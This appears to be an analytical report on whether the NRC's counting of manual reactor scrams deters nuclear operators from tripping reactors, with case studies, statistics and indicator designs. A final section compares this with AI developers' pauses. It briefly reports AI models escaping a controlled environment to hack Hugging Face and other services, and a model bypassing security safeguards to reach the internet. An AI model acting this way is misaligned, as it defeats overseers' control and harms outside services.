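The pilot also could not have changed what operators did, because the NRC continued to assess the volunteer plants by the existing indicators and applied no thresholds to the new figures. A supervisor who tripped a reactor at Salem in January 2001 added as much to the official count as one at a plant outside the pilot. Even with a perfect replacement indicator, the results would have looked the same whether or not the official count was discouraging operators from tripping reactors manually.

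In any case, there were too few scrams to draw a conclusion. If manual scrams made up the same share as in 1998 and 1999, about three of the eight were manual, and procedures probably required some of those. Even if the NRC had stopped counting manual scrams at these plants and the number had doubled to six, that would not have settled the question, because with an average of three, six or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. For a proper test, the NRC would have had to stop counting manual scrams at some plants for several years and compare them with the rest. It would presumably have been reluctant to do that in the first year of a process it had promised to apply to every plant in the same way.

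The NRC described the concern that an operator might hold back from a necessary manual scram to avoid a "hit" on the indicator, and found that the proposed replacements "do not resolve this concern". This finding was only about the replacements. It would hold whether the count deterred many operators or none, because the replacements kept whatever incentive the old indicator created. Merrifield had come closer in 2000 to saying that there was no problem, but he claimed only that it did not need an immediate solution.

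The NRC's technical basis document of October 2004 gives a shorter account. It mentions the pilot test and the industry's concern about operators, then says that the replacement would probably miss some scrams and that correcting this would complicate the indicator. It leaves out the finding that the replacement did not resolve the concern. The NRC had tested only whether a different definition would count the same events, but a reader who relied on this account could easily think it had tested whether counting manual scrams makes operators hesitate.

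## Is there evidence that operators have held back?

The pilot could not show whether the count makes crews hesitate, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The most direct evidence would be a case where operators should have scrammed the reactor but did so late or not at all, and a record shows they had the count in mind. Statistics could also help. If counting manual scrams discourages them, their share of all scrams should have fallen after April 2000. A plant one scram short of a white indicator should also make fewer manual trips than when its record is clean.

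Nobody appears to have published that last comparison. The manual share is known only roughly for the years before 2000, and it has hardly changed since. Investigators have described several missed trips in great detail, but in the cases below they gave other reasons for the delay.

### Forty-four minutes at Grand Gulf

On 17 June 2016, operators at Grand Gulf, a boiling water reactor in Mississippi run by Entergy, were testing the valves that admit steam to the turbine, with the reactor at about 65% power. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Task Force FAQ Log* (2017) includes Entergy's evaluation of the event. At 02:12, with one of the four steam paths closed for the test, a second closed unexpectedly. The valves on the other two paths kept opening and closing to control the pressure, and reactor power swung with them. The swings were about 10% most of the time and up to about 20% while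 the crew was working on the turbine controls.

The crew thought it could fix the problem. It tried to reopen the first valve, then tried again at about 02:30 and 02:48. It then inserted four control rods partway to reduce power, and planned to trip the reactor if this did not steady it. The rods made the swings smaller but also faster, which brought them into the range that an automatic monitor is set to detect. The monitor scrammed the reactor at 02:56.

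Entergy's managers concluded that the crew should have tripped the reactor within the first few minutes. According to the evaluation, the operators did not trip it because they believed the reactor was safe and they were already acting conservatively. They had dealt with a similar event in 2015 and wrongly assumed that this one had the same cause. They set no time limit for reopening the valve, and the supervisors who were supposed to oversee the response became absorbed in the repair. The shift manager phoned two managers during the event but gave neither enough detail to advise a trip.

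Entergy mainly blamed its own management for not training crews to make conservative decisions when no procedure fits. It listed poor communication, weak oversight and a missing procedure as contributing causes, but not the scram count. The manager who led the evaluation later represented Entergy in a dispute with the NRC over how the indicators should treat this event, so he was familiar with them. Still, the evaluation relied partly on interviews in which operators explained their actions to their employer, and neither side had much reason to mention pressure to avoid scrams.

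The NRC (2016) opened a special inspection that October to find out whether operators had responded appropriately to this and other events. Lochbaum (2017), in *Grand Gulf*, reports that the inspectors thought the crew had less discretion than Entergy's account suggests. After a 1988 power instability at the LaSalle plant in Illinois, the NRC had required boiling water reactors to adopt procedures for a prompt shutdown if power swung by 10% or more. According to Entergy's evaluation, the crew considered the procedure for such instabilities but ruled it out because they attributed the swings to the turbine valves. If the inspectors were right, the crew missed a required trip and not just a conservative one.

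Waiting had worse consequences than a prompt trip would have had. By the next day, Entergy had taken the shift manager and the control room supervisor off watch, interviewed them and tested them in the simulator. In a draft ruling, NRC staff proposed to count the event as one scram and three unplanned power changes. Two of the three were for the crew's decisions, at 02:27 and 02:49, to continue the test procedure instead of scramming or shutting down. Entergy argued that the event should count as a single scram. A trip at 02:15 would probably have counted that way, because a short disturbance that ends in a scram counts only toward the scram rate.

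### A required scram at Cooper

The clearest case of operators deciding against a scram occurred at the Cooper plant in Nebraska. On 7 July 2003, maintenance errors caused a valve to close and water to back up into two moisture separators, which dry the steam between stages of the turbine. Water that reaches the later stages can wreck the turbine, so two procedures required a manual scram if the high-level alarms on both separators were on at the same time. The NRC's *Cooper Nuclear Station* (2005) reconstructs the event from the alarm printout and the control room log.

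| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:59:17 | A feedwater heater overfills while the reactor is at full power |
| 16:01:37 | Both separator alarms are on, so the procedures require a manual scram |
| 16:04:00 | Both alarms have cleared, after being on together for nearly two minutes in all |
| 16:04:18 | The crew begins to reduce power rapidly |
| 16:05:00 | The shift manager logs that the plant is safe and stable |
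| 16:06:37 | One separator alarm returns for 23 seconds |

The operators seem to have missed the scram instruction at first, although it was in bold print. They found it when they reviewed the procedure after reducing power. They knew that another plant rule required them to carry out such an action even if the condition had since cleared. One crew member recommended a scram and another recommended against it. The shift manager called his supervisor, and they left the reactor running.

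According to the log, the shift manager thought it would not be prudent or conservative to scram the reactor and "challenge the plant with that additional transient". The NRC's inspectors replied that this argument would have been reasonable if the plant had been stable, but alarms were still coming in and power had not settled.

The NRC's Office of Investigations interviewed operators and managers to find out whether they had wilfully broken the procedures. The agency did not conclude that they had. It issued two violations, which it rated as having very low safety significance because the scram was meant to protect the turbine and all the safety equipment was available. The inspection report does not mention the scram indicator.

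Investigators had a better chance of uncovering a motive here than in most cases, because they were looking for deliberate disobedience and the crew had openly discussed whether to scram. But the shift manager's argument is also the NRC's argument for counting scrams, so a supervisor who had come to see scrams as bad because of the indicator could write the same log entry as one who had never heard of it.

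Cooper also shows that crews sometimes skip a trip that a procedure plainly requires, so the count could in principle affect required trips as well as discretionary ones. Cooper's management at first defended the crew's decision. The plant later changed the rule so that a shift manager could forgo certain immediate actions if the condition cleared at once, which gives supervisors more room for both good and bad judgement.

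### Hesitation without a manual count

Before the NRC's indicator included manual scrams, crews also tried to keep their reactors from tripping. In 1994, marsh grass clogged the cooling-water intake at Salem Unit 1, and the crew rapidly reduced power to keep the reactor running. According to the summary in Entergy's evaluation, the crew let the reactor coolant get too cold, then withdrew control rods for about 55 seconds to warm it. Power rose until the reactor scrammed automatically, which the crew had not expected.

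The NRC's indicator still counted only automatic scrams, so the crew had a reason to trip the reactor early, but they kept operating it. INPO concluded from the event that operators should trip "without hesitation when faced with uncertain or degrading conditions", and that managers should say so clearly and often. Two years later, INPO reviewed nine other events and found that some operators had been reluctant to question their colleagues' actions. A crew can therefore hold back because it wants to solve the problem or because nobody speaks up.

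An engineer, Larry Criscione, alleged that operators at the Callaway plant in Missouri delayed inserting the control rods in October 2003 to hide a mistake from senior managers. The reactor had shut itself down during a power reduction, and the crew did not notice for about an hour. After an alarm made the situation clear, they took another 40 minutes to insert the rods. An elected official described the incident in the NRC's 2011 survey about the oversight process, and the NRC replied that it had found no evidence of a cover-up. The scram count could hardly have been the reason for the delay, because the indicator does not cover trips of a reactor that is already subcritical.

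Other crews have acted quickly. On 12 December 2018, operators at Grand Gulf saw an unexpected rise in reactor power while the plant was at full power and shut the reactor down as a precaution, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Special Inspection Initiated at Grand Gulf Nuclear Power Plant*. The Natchez Democrat's *Another outage at Grand Gulf nuclear plant in southwest Mississippi raises concerns* attributes the problem to a turbine bypass valve and counts at least six unplanned drops in the plant's output in 15 months. The crew therefore shut the reactor down despite having a poor record to worry about. The NRC sent two inspectors for about a week, but its stated purpose was to understand some equipment problems that had come up.

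The retraining after 2016 may have helped, but one good decision is not enough to show that. These cases are also not a representative sample, because investigators are most likely to examine a late trip when the automatic system has to act or the crew has broken a written rule. If a crew waits in a doubtful case and the fault goes away, there may be no scram and no event report.

### What plants told the NRC

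The NRC has also asked people outside the agency whether its oversight process has unintended consequences. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics* describes the feedback after the first year as mixed. In the NRC's survey for 2009, NEI, one nuclear operating company, two groups of utilities and an individual at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas answered the question. None mentioned manual scrams in their answers to it, and neither did the respondents in 2011. An NRC working group that reviewed the process in 2013 found no broad concerns about its framework in interviews and written comments.

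NEI's later silence about manual scrams is the most informative evidence. Nine years after its letter on the subject, NEI wrote that the process had in general "avoided unintended consequences" and raised other complaints, including one about how to round the figures in a safety-system index. If NEI had still considered hesitant operators a serious problem, it would probably have mentioned them ahead of an issue as minor as rounding. It may, however, have given up on the subject after the NRC rejected the replacement indicator.

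Dennis Mosebey, the respondent from Wolf Creek, described a similar problem with a different indicator, which counts safety system failures. The NRC had changed how it treated reports of these failures, and he feared that staff would now not report doubtful cases. "In the past if one was uncertain it was best to report," he wrote, whereas a plant might now wait for more investigation. This was a prediction rather than a report of something that had happened. But it suggests that someone at a plant who was worried about an indicator's effect on caution was willing to tell the NRC so under his own name.

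These surveys are weak evidence about control rooms. The NRC asked a general question about a large programme, and most replies came from organisations writing for many plants. One member of the public asked in 2011 what "unintended" consequences were, and the staff admitted they had no official definition. It would be much more useful to ask shift supervisors, in an anonymous survey, whether they had ever thought about the scram count while deciding whether to trip.

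### The manual share before and after 2000

Scram totals do not depend on what anyone is willing to admit. The table compares NukeWorker's log with the figures in Spector's papers for 1998 and 1999, the last two full years before the NRC began counting manual scrams in its indicator.

| Period | Scrams | Manual | Manual share | Manual per year | Automatic per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | 178 | 67 | 38% | 34 | 56 |
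| January 2011–November 2026 | 779 | 315 | 40% | 20 | 29 |

NukeWorker's tally is unofficial. The NRC keeps its own dashboard, also from 2011. NRC staff compile it by reading event reports and judging whether each shutdown was rapid, unplanned and a response to an unexpected problem. The NRC warns that some of these events may not meet the rules for the performance indicator. The figures for 1998 and 1999 cover only scrams at power, so the two rows are not strictly comparable.

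Both kinds of scram have become much rarer. The NRC found 92 in 2000, while NukeWorker's annual total peaked at 69 in 2013 and averaged 41 over the last five full years. There were 19 in 2026 up to 10 November. Between the two periods in the table, manual scrams per year fell by about 40% and automatic scrams fell by a little more, so the manual share rose slightly.

If the new count had discouraged many manual trips, their share should have fallen. Before 2000, the NRC's automatic-only indicator gave plants a mild reason to trip manually, so the change removed that incentive and added one against tripping manually. The lack of a visible drop is therefore some evidence against a large effect.

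A small effect would be hard to detect in these figures. With only 178 scrams in the baseline, chance could have shifted the manual share by about seven percentage points in either direction. Taking both periods into account, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 11. If a quarter of the 67 manual scrams were discretionary, and the count had prevented a fifth of those, operators would have made about three fewer trips in two years. The manual share would have fallen by little more than one point, which is too small a change to detect here, though one of those three trips might have mattered a great deal.

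A steady or rising manual share can also hide a decline in caution. Suppose that of 100 scrams, 62 are automatic and 38 are manual, and 8 of the manual ones are discretionary. Better turbine controls then prevent 20 of the automatic scrams. Crews also hold back in half of the discretionary cases, and two of those four end in an automatic scram anyway. That leaves 34 manual scrams out of 78, so the manual share has risen from 38% to 44% even though crews make half as many discretionary trips.

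Procedure changes have a similar effect. Less than two months after the 2016 event, Grand Gulf issued a new procedure for failures of reactor pressure control. If such a procedure tells the crew to trip at a specified point, some scrams that would have been automatic become manual. This raises the manual share without making operators more cautious when the decision is left to them.

The share also doesn't reflect timing. A trip counts as manual whether a crew makes it at the first sign of trouble or after struggling with a failing pump for 20 minutes, seconds before the automatic system would have acted. The time between the first alarm and the trip would be a better measure of hesitation, and plant computers record it. Two years after the event at Cooper, the NRC's inspectors were able to reconstruct it to the second.

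The comparison also skips 2000 to 2010, when operators were adjusting to the new count and any effect would have been easiest to see. A longer baseline would help too. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Statistical data on reactor scrams* (1995), compiled from member countries' reports, charts scrams per reactor from 1989 to 1993 and the signals that triggered them. A researcher could perhaps use those reports to work out what share of the scrams were manual.

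### Economic studies of incentives and safety

Economists have studied a stronger financial incentive than the scram count. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The new owners sold electricity at market prices instead of prices set by regulators, so they had more to lose from an outage. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

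She found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. The unsafe events included fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and initiating events, according to LSE (2014), a university blog article about the study. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, but they held up when she varied the method.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a later paper on the same question, identifies several problems with the data and methods of earlier work on initiating events, which it defines as unplanned emergency shutdowns of a reactor. Correcting these problems made the estimated effect of the sales much smaller. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis stopped before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. On this evidence, the sales did not clearly make reactors safer, but there is no sign that they increased emergency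 shutdowns.

The choice of measure is a more basic problem for judging whether operators have hesitated to trip. A study that treats every scram as an unsafe event cannot distinguish better maintenance from greater reluctance to trip, since either could reduce scrams and raise output. Fires are a better measure because a crew cannot prevent one by postponing a scram.

Comparing manual and automatic scrams before and after each sale would help to separate the two explanations. Better maintenance should reduce both, whereas hesitation should reduce manual scrams and leave automatic ones unchanged or slightly higher. The result would show whether the cost of lost electricity affects crews' decisions.

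### Plants one scram away from white

Hausman's method cannot isolate the effect of counting manual scrams, because the NRC began counting them at every plant at the same time, leaving no comparison group. But the pressure to avoid another scram varies with how close a plant is to the threshold.

A researcher could use this variation, but would have to allow for the unreliable equipment that plants with three recent scrams often have, which makes them likely to scram again. In NukeWorker's log, the average reactor had between seven and eight scrams over the whole period, while one had 29. The researcher would therefore do better to compare each plant with itself at different times, and to check whether manual scrams become a smaller share of its total as it approaches the threshold.

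Few scrams would be available for such a study. If the 92 scrams of 2000 had been spread at random over roughly 100 reactors, about five reactors would have had exactly three, and together they would have made about two manual trips in the following year. At today's lower rate, plants with exactly three scrams would together make about one manual trip every seven years. Scrams cluster at troubled plants, which increases these numbers. But even if a researcher expected 20 such trips over the life of the oversight process and found only 15, a shortfall that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

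## Which ways of counting spare the cautious trip, and what do they lose?

The available evidence neither establishes nor rules out that counting manual scrams makes a few crews wait too long to trip the reactor. Although nobody has measured this harm, removing the incentive to wait may still be worthwhile if the drawbacks are small. The usual drawback is that the regulator loses information about how plants are running.

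### Leaving manual scrams out

The simplest way to spare the cautious trip is to leave manual scrams out of the count, as INPO did. With UNIPEDE, an international association of electricity producers, it drew up ten indicators for worldwide use, including unplanned automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours. WANO's governing board adopted the set as a first draft at its first meeting in May 1989, according to INPO's history of the indicators in Taylor. The list gives no reason for the word "automatic", but Pate said INPO didn't publish manual figures because drawing attention to them "adds to the worry that an operator will have" about starting a scram.

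The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) also leaves manual trips out of its trip rate. On its *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* form, plants use much the same formula as the NRC but enter only unplanned automatic trips. The CNSC gives no reason for the difference on the form.

A rate that counts only automatic scrams can miss an equipment failure that leads operators to scram the reactor manually. *PRIS-WEDAS*, a 2015 manual for people who enter data into the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) database of the world's power reactors, gives an example in which a main feedwater pump stops at full power. Operators try to restart it and reduce power, but they cannot hold the water level, so they scram the reactor just before the level reaches the automatic setpoint. The automatic rate excludes this scram but would have included it if the crew had been slightly slower.

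Counting only automatic scrams can lower a plant's rate considerably. A sample plant in the IAEA's *The Power Reactor Information System (PRIS) and its Extension to Non-electrical Applications* (2005) has two automatic and four manual scrams in 6,566 critical hours. Per 7,000 critical hours, its automatic rate is 2.1 and its total rate is 6.4 (the IAEA prints 6.3). By the NRC's thresholds, the automatic rate would be green and the total rate yellow.

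An indicator that counts only automatic scrams favours early manual trips and, as the decision model suggested, may reward needless ones. It also allows the gaming that the NRC described in 1989, in which operators trip the reactor manually moments before the automatic system would. This does little harm to the reactor, which shuts down slightly sooner, but it makes the plant's record look better than it should.

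The IAEA's rules make another kind of gaming possible. If operators trip the turbine by hand to protect it, and the reactor then scrams automatically, the IAEA classes the scram as manual. Someone has to judge afterwards whether the operators made "a conscious decision" to protect equipment or limit the upset, and a plant with a high automatic scram rate has a reason to conclude that they did.

Automatic scrams have also become too rare to distinguish most American plants. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) gives a median of 7.3 per reactor in 1980 and zero by the late 1990s. Since 2011, roughly 100 reactors have had a combined average of about 29 a year. If these occurred at random, about three quarters of reactors would have none in a given year. The indicator could still identify a very bad plant, but it would be of little use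 for comparing the others.

This may be one reason total counts came back. By 2005 the IAEA was defining a total-scram rate alongside the automatic-scram rate, though it gave both the same purpose and did not explain why it had two. INPO's position also seems to have softened. An industry chart in Nuclear News (2013) adds manual and automatic scrams together for each year from 2001, and NEI includes a similar chart among INPO's indicators. But these are national totals, which put little pressure on any one plant, so INPO could publish them and still think it unwise to publish a manual count for each reactor.

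### Reporting the two kinds separately

Canada records manual trips on a second form, CNSC's *Number of Unplanned Transients*. For each reactor trip, the plant enters the date, the power level beforehand, the measurement involved, and whether the trip was automatic or manual. It does the same for "stepbacks" and "setbacks", which are fast and gradual power reductions that stop short of a trip. The regulator can therefore see a manual trip over a failing feedwater pump, which the trip rate leaves out. The IAEA also collects the numbers of automatic and manual trips separately and checks them against each plant's record of outages.

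How this affects an operator depends on what other people do with the manual figure. Suppose a manual trip brings only a fraction r of the penalty m that an automatic scram brings. The operator in the earlier decision model then does better to trip when

pL > (1 − q)C + (r − q)m.

As before, q is the chance that waiting ends in an automatic scram. The amount a manual trip adds to the count, r, is 1 if the indicator counts all scrams and 0 if it counts only automatic ones. When r equals q, the count doesn't affect the decision, because tripping and waiting add the same amount to it on average.

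A regulator might compromise by counting each manual scram as half a scram, but the effect on the crew's decision would depend on q, which varies from case to case. It might be 0.9 for a pump that is clearly failing and 0.1 for a strange reading that may come from a bad sensor. Using the earlier values of L = 1,000, C = 20 and m = 10, a crew with the strange reading would trip at a 1.8% chance of serious damage if nobody counted scrams, and at 2.2% under the half-weight rule. With the failing pump, the half-weight rule would lead the crew to trip even if it saw no danger.

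The half-weight rule encourages operators to trip the reactor when the automatic system would probably have done so anyway. It still discourages them from tripping it because of a strange reading, which is the case that worries critics most. To avoid discouraging that trip, the indicator would have to give manual scrams almost no weight.

Readers can also easily add separate counts of manual and automatic scrams together. NukeWorker combines the two and ranks each plant against the rest of the fleet on the principle "fewer = better". An executive who cares about such rankings would have a reason to want fewer manual trips, whatever formula the regulator uses.

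### Sorting scrams by cause or by consequence

To prevent scrams, engineers already sort them by cause. *Nuclear Plant Journal* (2019) describes work by EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, on single-point vulnerabilities, which are components whose failure alone can trip the reactor. It reports that vulnerabilities plants had not recognised caused half of the 38 American scrams in 2017, and that EPRI and INPO now have plants flag such scrams when reporting them. An industry conference paper, *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, found that scrams most often began with the turbine-generator or the systems that return water from the condenser, and that scram rates differed greatly between plants of similar age and design.

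A manager can use this information to decide what to repair, which is hard to do from a scram rate alone. But labelling the causes changes an operator's incentive only if some scrams are then left out of the count.

The NRC could exempt a manual trip if a reviewer found that the crew had tripped the reactor while in doubt and that no procedure required it. Commissioner Diaz raised a related idea in 2000 when he asked for a look at what leads operators to trip, and the NRC already exempts shutdowns made ahead of a tornado. The exemption would not need a new review, because inspectors already follow up every unplanned scram.

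But the supervisor must act before anyone rules on the exemption, so r in the formula above becomes the chance that the reviewer refuses it. A supervisor with a strange reading and a q of 0.1 is still discouraged from tripping if the chance of refusal seems higher than one in ten. The NRC could make refusal seem less likely by publishing clear rules and ruling generously for a few years.

If discretionary trips were exempt from the count, plants would probably try to make required trips look discretionary. A procedure that requires a trip when the crew "cannot maintain" a water level lets the owner argue that the crew acted before that point. The exemption would also hide some problems. A plant with badly maintained sensors might make several cautious trips a year, each of them justified, and together they would be good evidence of poor maintenance. Publishing the number of exempted trips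 beside the rate would preserve that evidence but bring back some of the pressure not to trip.

Another option is to count only complicated scrams, as the NRC does in the companion indicator that NEI wants to abolish. Used alone, this count would spare most early trips, but a plant with five uncomplicated scrams in a year would have a perfect score. The result also depends on a plant's design. Riti argues that the criteria for a complicated scram fit the AP1000 poorly, a newer American reactor whose emergency cooling relies on natural forces instead of powered pumps.

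Counting complications could also lead crews to hesitate after the scram instead of before it. One of the NRC's tests is whether the crew needed further emergency procedures after the scram, so a crew that knew this might be slow to start one. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the argument is the same as for manual trips, and the delay would come when the plant was already in difficulty.

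### One plant-year under four designs

A hypothetical reactor is critical for 7,000 hours in a year, so its scram rate per 7,000 critical hours equals its number of scrams. A generator fault causes one automatic scram, after which everything works properly. A second automatic scram is complicated because it follows a complete loss of feedwater. Operators trip the reactor manually once because a procedure requires it and once because of a reading they cannot explain. On a fifth occasion, they should trip the reactor when a pump fails, but they keep trying to save the pump, and it recovers.

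| Event | Total-scram indicator | Automatic-only indicator | Conservative trips exempt | Complicated scrams only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scram, generator fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Automatic scram, feedwater lost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Required manual scram | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative manual trip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed trip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year's count | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With the NRC's present threshold of 3.0, the total-scram indicator is white. The exemption brings the rate to exactly 3.0, which is still green. The automatic-only rate of 2.0 is also green, but it would be white if the NRC lowered the threshold to about 1.9 to account for leaving out manual scrams. The complicated-scram indicator is green because it turns white only at two.

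Suppose the crew had not tripped the reactor in response to the strange reading. The next table gives the year's count for each possible outcome, assuming any late automatic scram was uncomplicated.

| What the crew does about the strange reading | Total-scram indicator | Automatic-only indicator | Conservative trips exempt | Complicated scrams only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips the reactor | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
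| Waits, and the reading returns to normal | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Waits, and the automatic system acts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Under the total-scram indicator, waiting can only improve the plant's count. If the reading returns to normal, the indicator goes back to green, even though the crew may have taken a serious risk. Waiting can only worsen the count under the automatic-only indicator and the exemption. The count of complicated scrams is the same in every row, but if the late scram were complicated, the count would rise to two and the indicator would turn white.

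None of the four designs counts the missed trip, because a scram count can include only reactors that scrammed. If the pump had failed completely and the automatic system had acted, three of the designs would have counted an ordinary automatic scram, and none would have shown the crew's delay. A large power reduction during the delay might have added to the separate count of power changes, as the NRC's staff proposed after the 2016 event at Grand Gulf, but that count also does not show whether the crew should have tripped the reactor.

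### Making each trip matter less

A regulator can keep counting every scram but set the threshold high enough that one more rarely pushes a reactor over it. Taiwan lists the same limits as the NRC (3, 6 and 25) in the Nuclear Safety Commission's *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, also for manual and automatic scrams combined. Scrams are now so rare in the United States that the threshold of 3.0 has become generous. If 41 scrams a year were spread at random among 95 reactors, a reactor somewhere in the country would have four or more in a year only about once a decade.

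The drawback is that a plant can get much worse before anyone has to respond. A reactor could go from one scram every three years to three a year and stay green. Staff at a plant just below the threshold still have as much reason to avoid the next scram. If they aren't sure a shutdown is needed, they might wait a few weeks until an old scram drops out of the four-quarter count.

Averaging over a longer period reduces the effect of each trip but makes it last longer. The IAEA compares individual reactors over three years because so few scrams happen in a single year. For a reactor with 8,000 critical hours a year, one more scram adds 0.9 to a one-year rate per 7,000 critical hours and 0.3 to a three-year rate, but it stays in the three-year rate three times as long. The NRC complained that events also stayed too long in its old indicator for lost heat removal.

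INPO tried to limit the pressure by controlling who dealt with the figures. It discussed them mainly with executives. According to the letter in Taylor, the teams it sent to evaluate plants could not base a finding on a comparison of indicators and had to address the weakness itself instead of "a possible symptom". For example, an evaluator could criticise poor turbine maintenance, but not simply a high number of scrams.

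The NRC could not easily copy the rest of INPO's approach, because the NRC publishes each plant's indicators, and keeping them private would prevent state officials and the public from checking its judgements. Operators also need to hear about scrams at their own and other plants to learn from them. Even if the figure were secret, a manager who knew it could still tell a supervisor to "be sure" before tripping the reactor. Neither would have to mention the count, so an investigator would have trouble tracing the pressure back to it.

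### Procedures and protection

A written procedure can specify when to trip the reactor so that the supervisor doesn't have to decide, as with the NRC's rule on power swings after the LaSalle event. A clear rule counters hesitation, whether it comes from the scram count, the cost of lost electricity or a wish to solve the problem. The resulting scrams remain in the total count, so the regulator loses no information.

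But procedures cover only conditions that somebody has foreseen, and a crew can persuade itself not to follow one, as at Grand Gulf in 2016. Managers also influence how procedures are written, and if they want fewer scrams, they can choose a manual trip condition so close to the automatic setpoint that the procedure makes little difference.

Strict procedures will also cause some needless trips. By the NRC's generic figures, a scram carries very roughly a few chances in a million of core damage. If a new rule caused ten extra trips a year across the country, it would raise the national risk of core damage by a few chances in 100,000 a year. That increase is worth accepting if the rule prevents even an occasional dangerous delay, but a regulator would have to judge how often it does.

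Managers can also protect the person who trips the reactor. Pate wrote that an operator should see himself as "a key factor" in preventing accidents. A company could support this with a written promise that nobody will lose pay, promotion or a place in the control room over a trip made in good faith. Unlike the exemptions, the promise would lower the supervisor's own share of the penalty while leaving every scram on record.

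Such a promise should cover only the decision to trip. Otherwise a crew that caused the problem through carelessness could trip the reactor and claim protection for the earlier mistake. The promise also works only if supervisors believe it, and a manager who responds to a cautious trip with an hour of hostile questions could undermine it without breaking its terms. The promise doesn't change executives' interest in the plant's colour, so they may still pressure the managers who made it.

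### Looking for missed trips

Someone has to look for missed trips directly, and INPO was already inclined to rely on people more than on numbers. In 1986 it wrote that it learned "far more" about a plant's performance and safety margin from an evaluation team's visit than from the indicators. Pate added in 1989 that the indicators could lag actual performance by months or even years.

The NRC has examined individual delays, such as those at Cooper and Grand Gulf, but a missed trip that ends well may leave no event report. To find such cases, inspectors could pick several weeks at random and search the plant computer's records for times when a measurement came close to a setpoint, or met a procedure's condition for a trip, and no scram followed. They could then interview the crew. When following up a scram, they could also record the time from the first alarm to the trip. This would take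 little work but would miss every case in which the fault went away without a scram.

Comparing the numbers of manual and automatic scrams is an easier way to look for a reluctant crew, but the evidence is too weak to support a finding. About 40% of American scrams are manual, so if each scram were manual or automatic by chance, five in a row would all be automatic about 8% of the time. The comparison might still help inspectors choose which plant to visit.

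A regulator could also give crews ambiguous faults in a simulator and time their responses. This would be a good test of whether they recognise danger, but it would reveal little about whether the scram count makes them hesitate, because a simulated trip loses no electricity and adds nothing to the plant's record, and the crews know they are being watched.

Hindsight makes any review of real events difficult. An inspector who knows that a pump failed completely can easily say that the crew should have tripped the reactor, while one who knows that it recovered may be too forgiving. Giving some reviewers only the readings available when the crew decided would help. Even then, experienced operators will disagree about some cases, so a reviewer should be slow to blame a crew for a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

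For the same reason, turning missed trips into another performance indicator would be a mistake. Plants would have an incentive to trip the reactor over trivial readings, dispute every case, and write less in their logs. At Cooper, inspectors could assess the decision not to scram partly because the shift manager had recorded his reasons. Treating missed trips as inspection findings, with the circumstances described in full, would be safer, but it takes inspectors' time, which the NRC is cutting.

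## What counts against an AI developer that pauses?

When companies that build advanced AI get a worrying test result they can't interpret, they face a choice much like the control room crew's. No regulator, index or contract appears to count their pauses as the NRC counts scrams, although most contracts are private and one of them might. A pause can still look bad on other measures that reflect its effects on sales, release dates or a company's reputation.

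### Kinds of halt

A precautionary halt is a developer's voluntary decision to stop or delay the training, release or use of an AI system because of a suspected danger. The disadvantage to the developer depends mainly on what it stops.

A developer can stop a training run or delay one. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training software rewards successful attempts. If the developer halts either stage, customers notice nothing at first because they are using earlier models.

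A developer that delays the release of a finished model loses sales, and rivals may release theirs in the meantime. Withdrawing a model that customers already use interrupts their work the same day. Suspending the AI agents that the developer's own staff use (programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser) slows the company's research, but customers may never hear of it.

Governments can also force a halt. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, which develops Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Because Anthropic had no choice, the episode may show how a withdrawal harms a developer, but not whether a company would make one voluntarily. Delays for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, are not precautionary halts either, though outsiders may be unable to tell the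 difference.

### Two companies that stopped

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the suspended work case by case.

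A second worry arose in early August, when OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. It paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

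OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, and the remark covers the engineering work as well as the pauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive also said the shift towards safety would have a cost, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

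Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) framed the August pause as backing down, not simply as prudence. It contrasted the pause with Anthropic's insistence days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. The article noted that the two companies might now release models on different timetables while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a headline could make an executive reluctant to announce the next pause.

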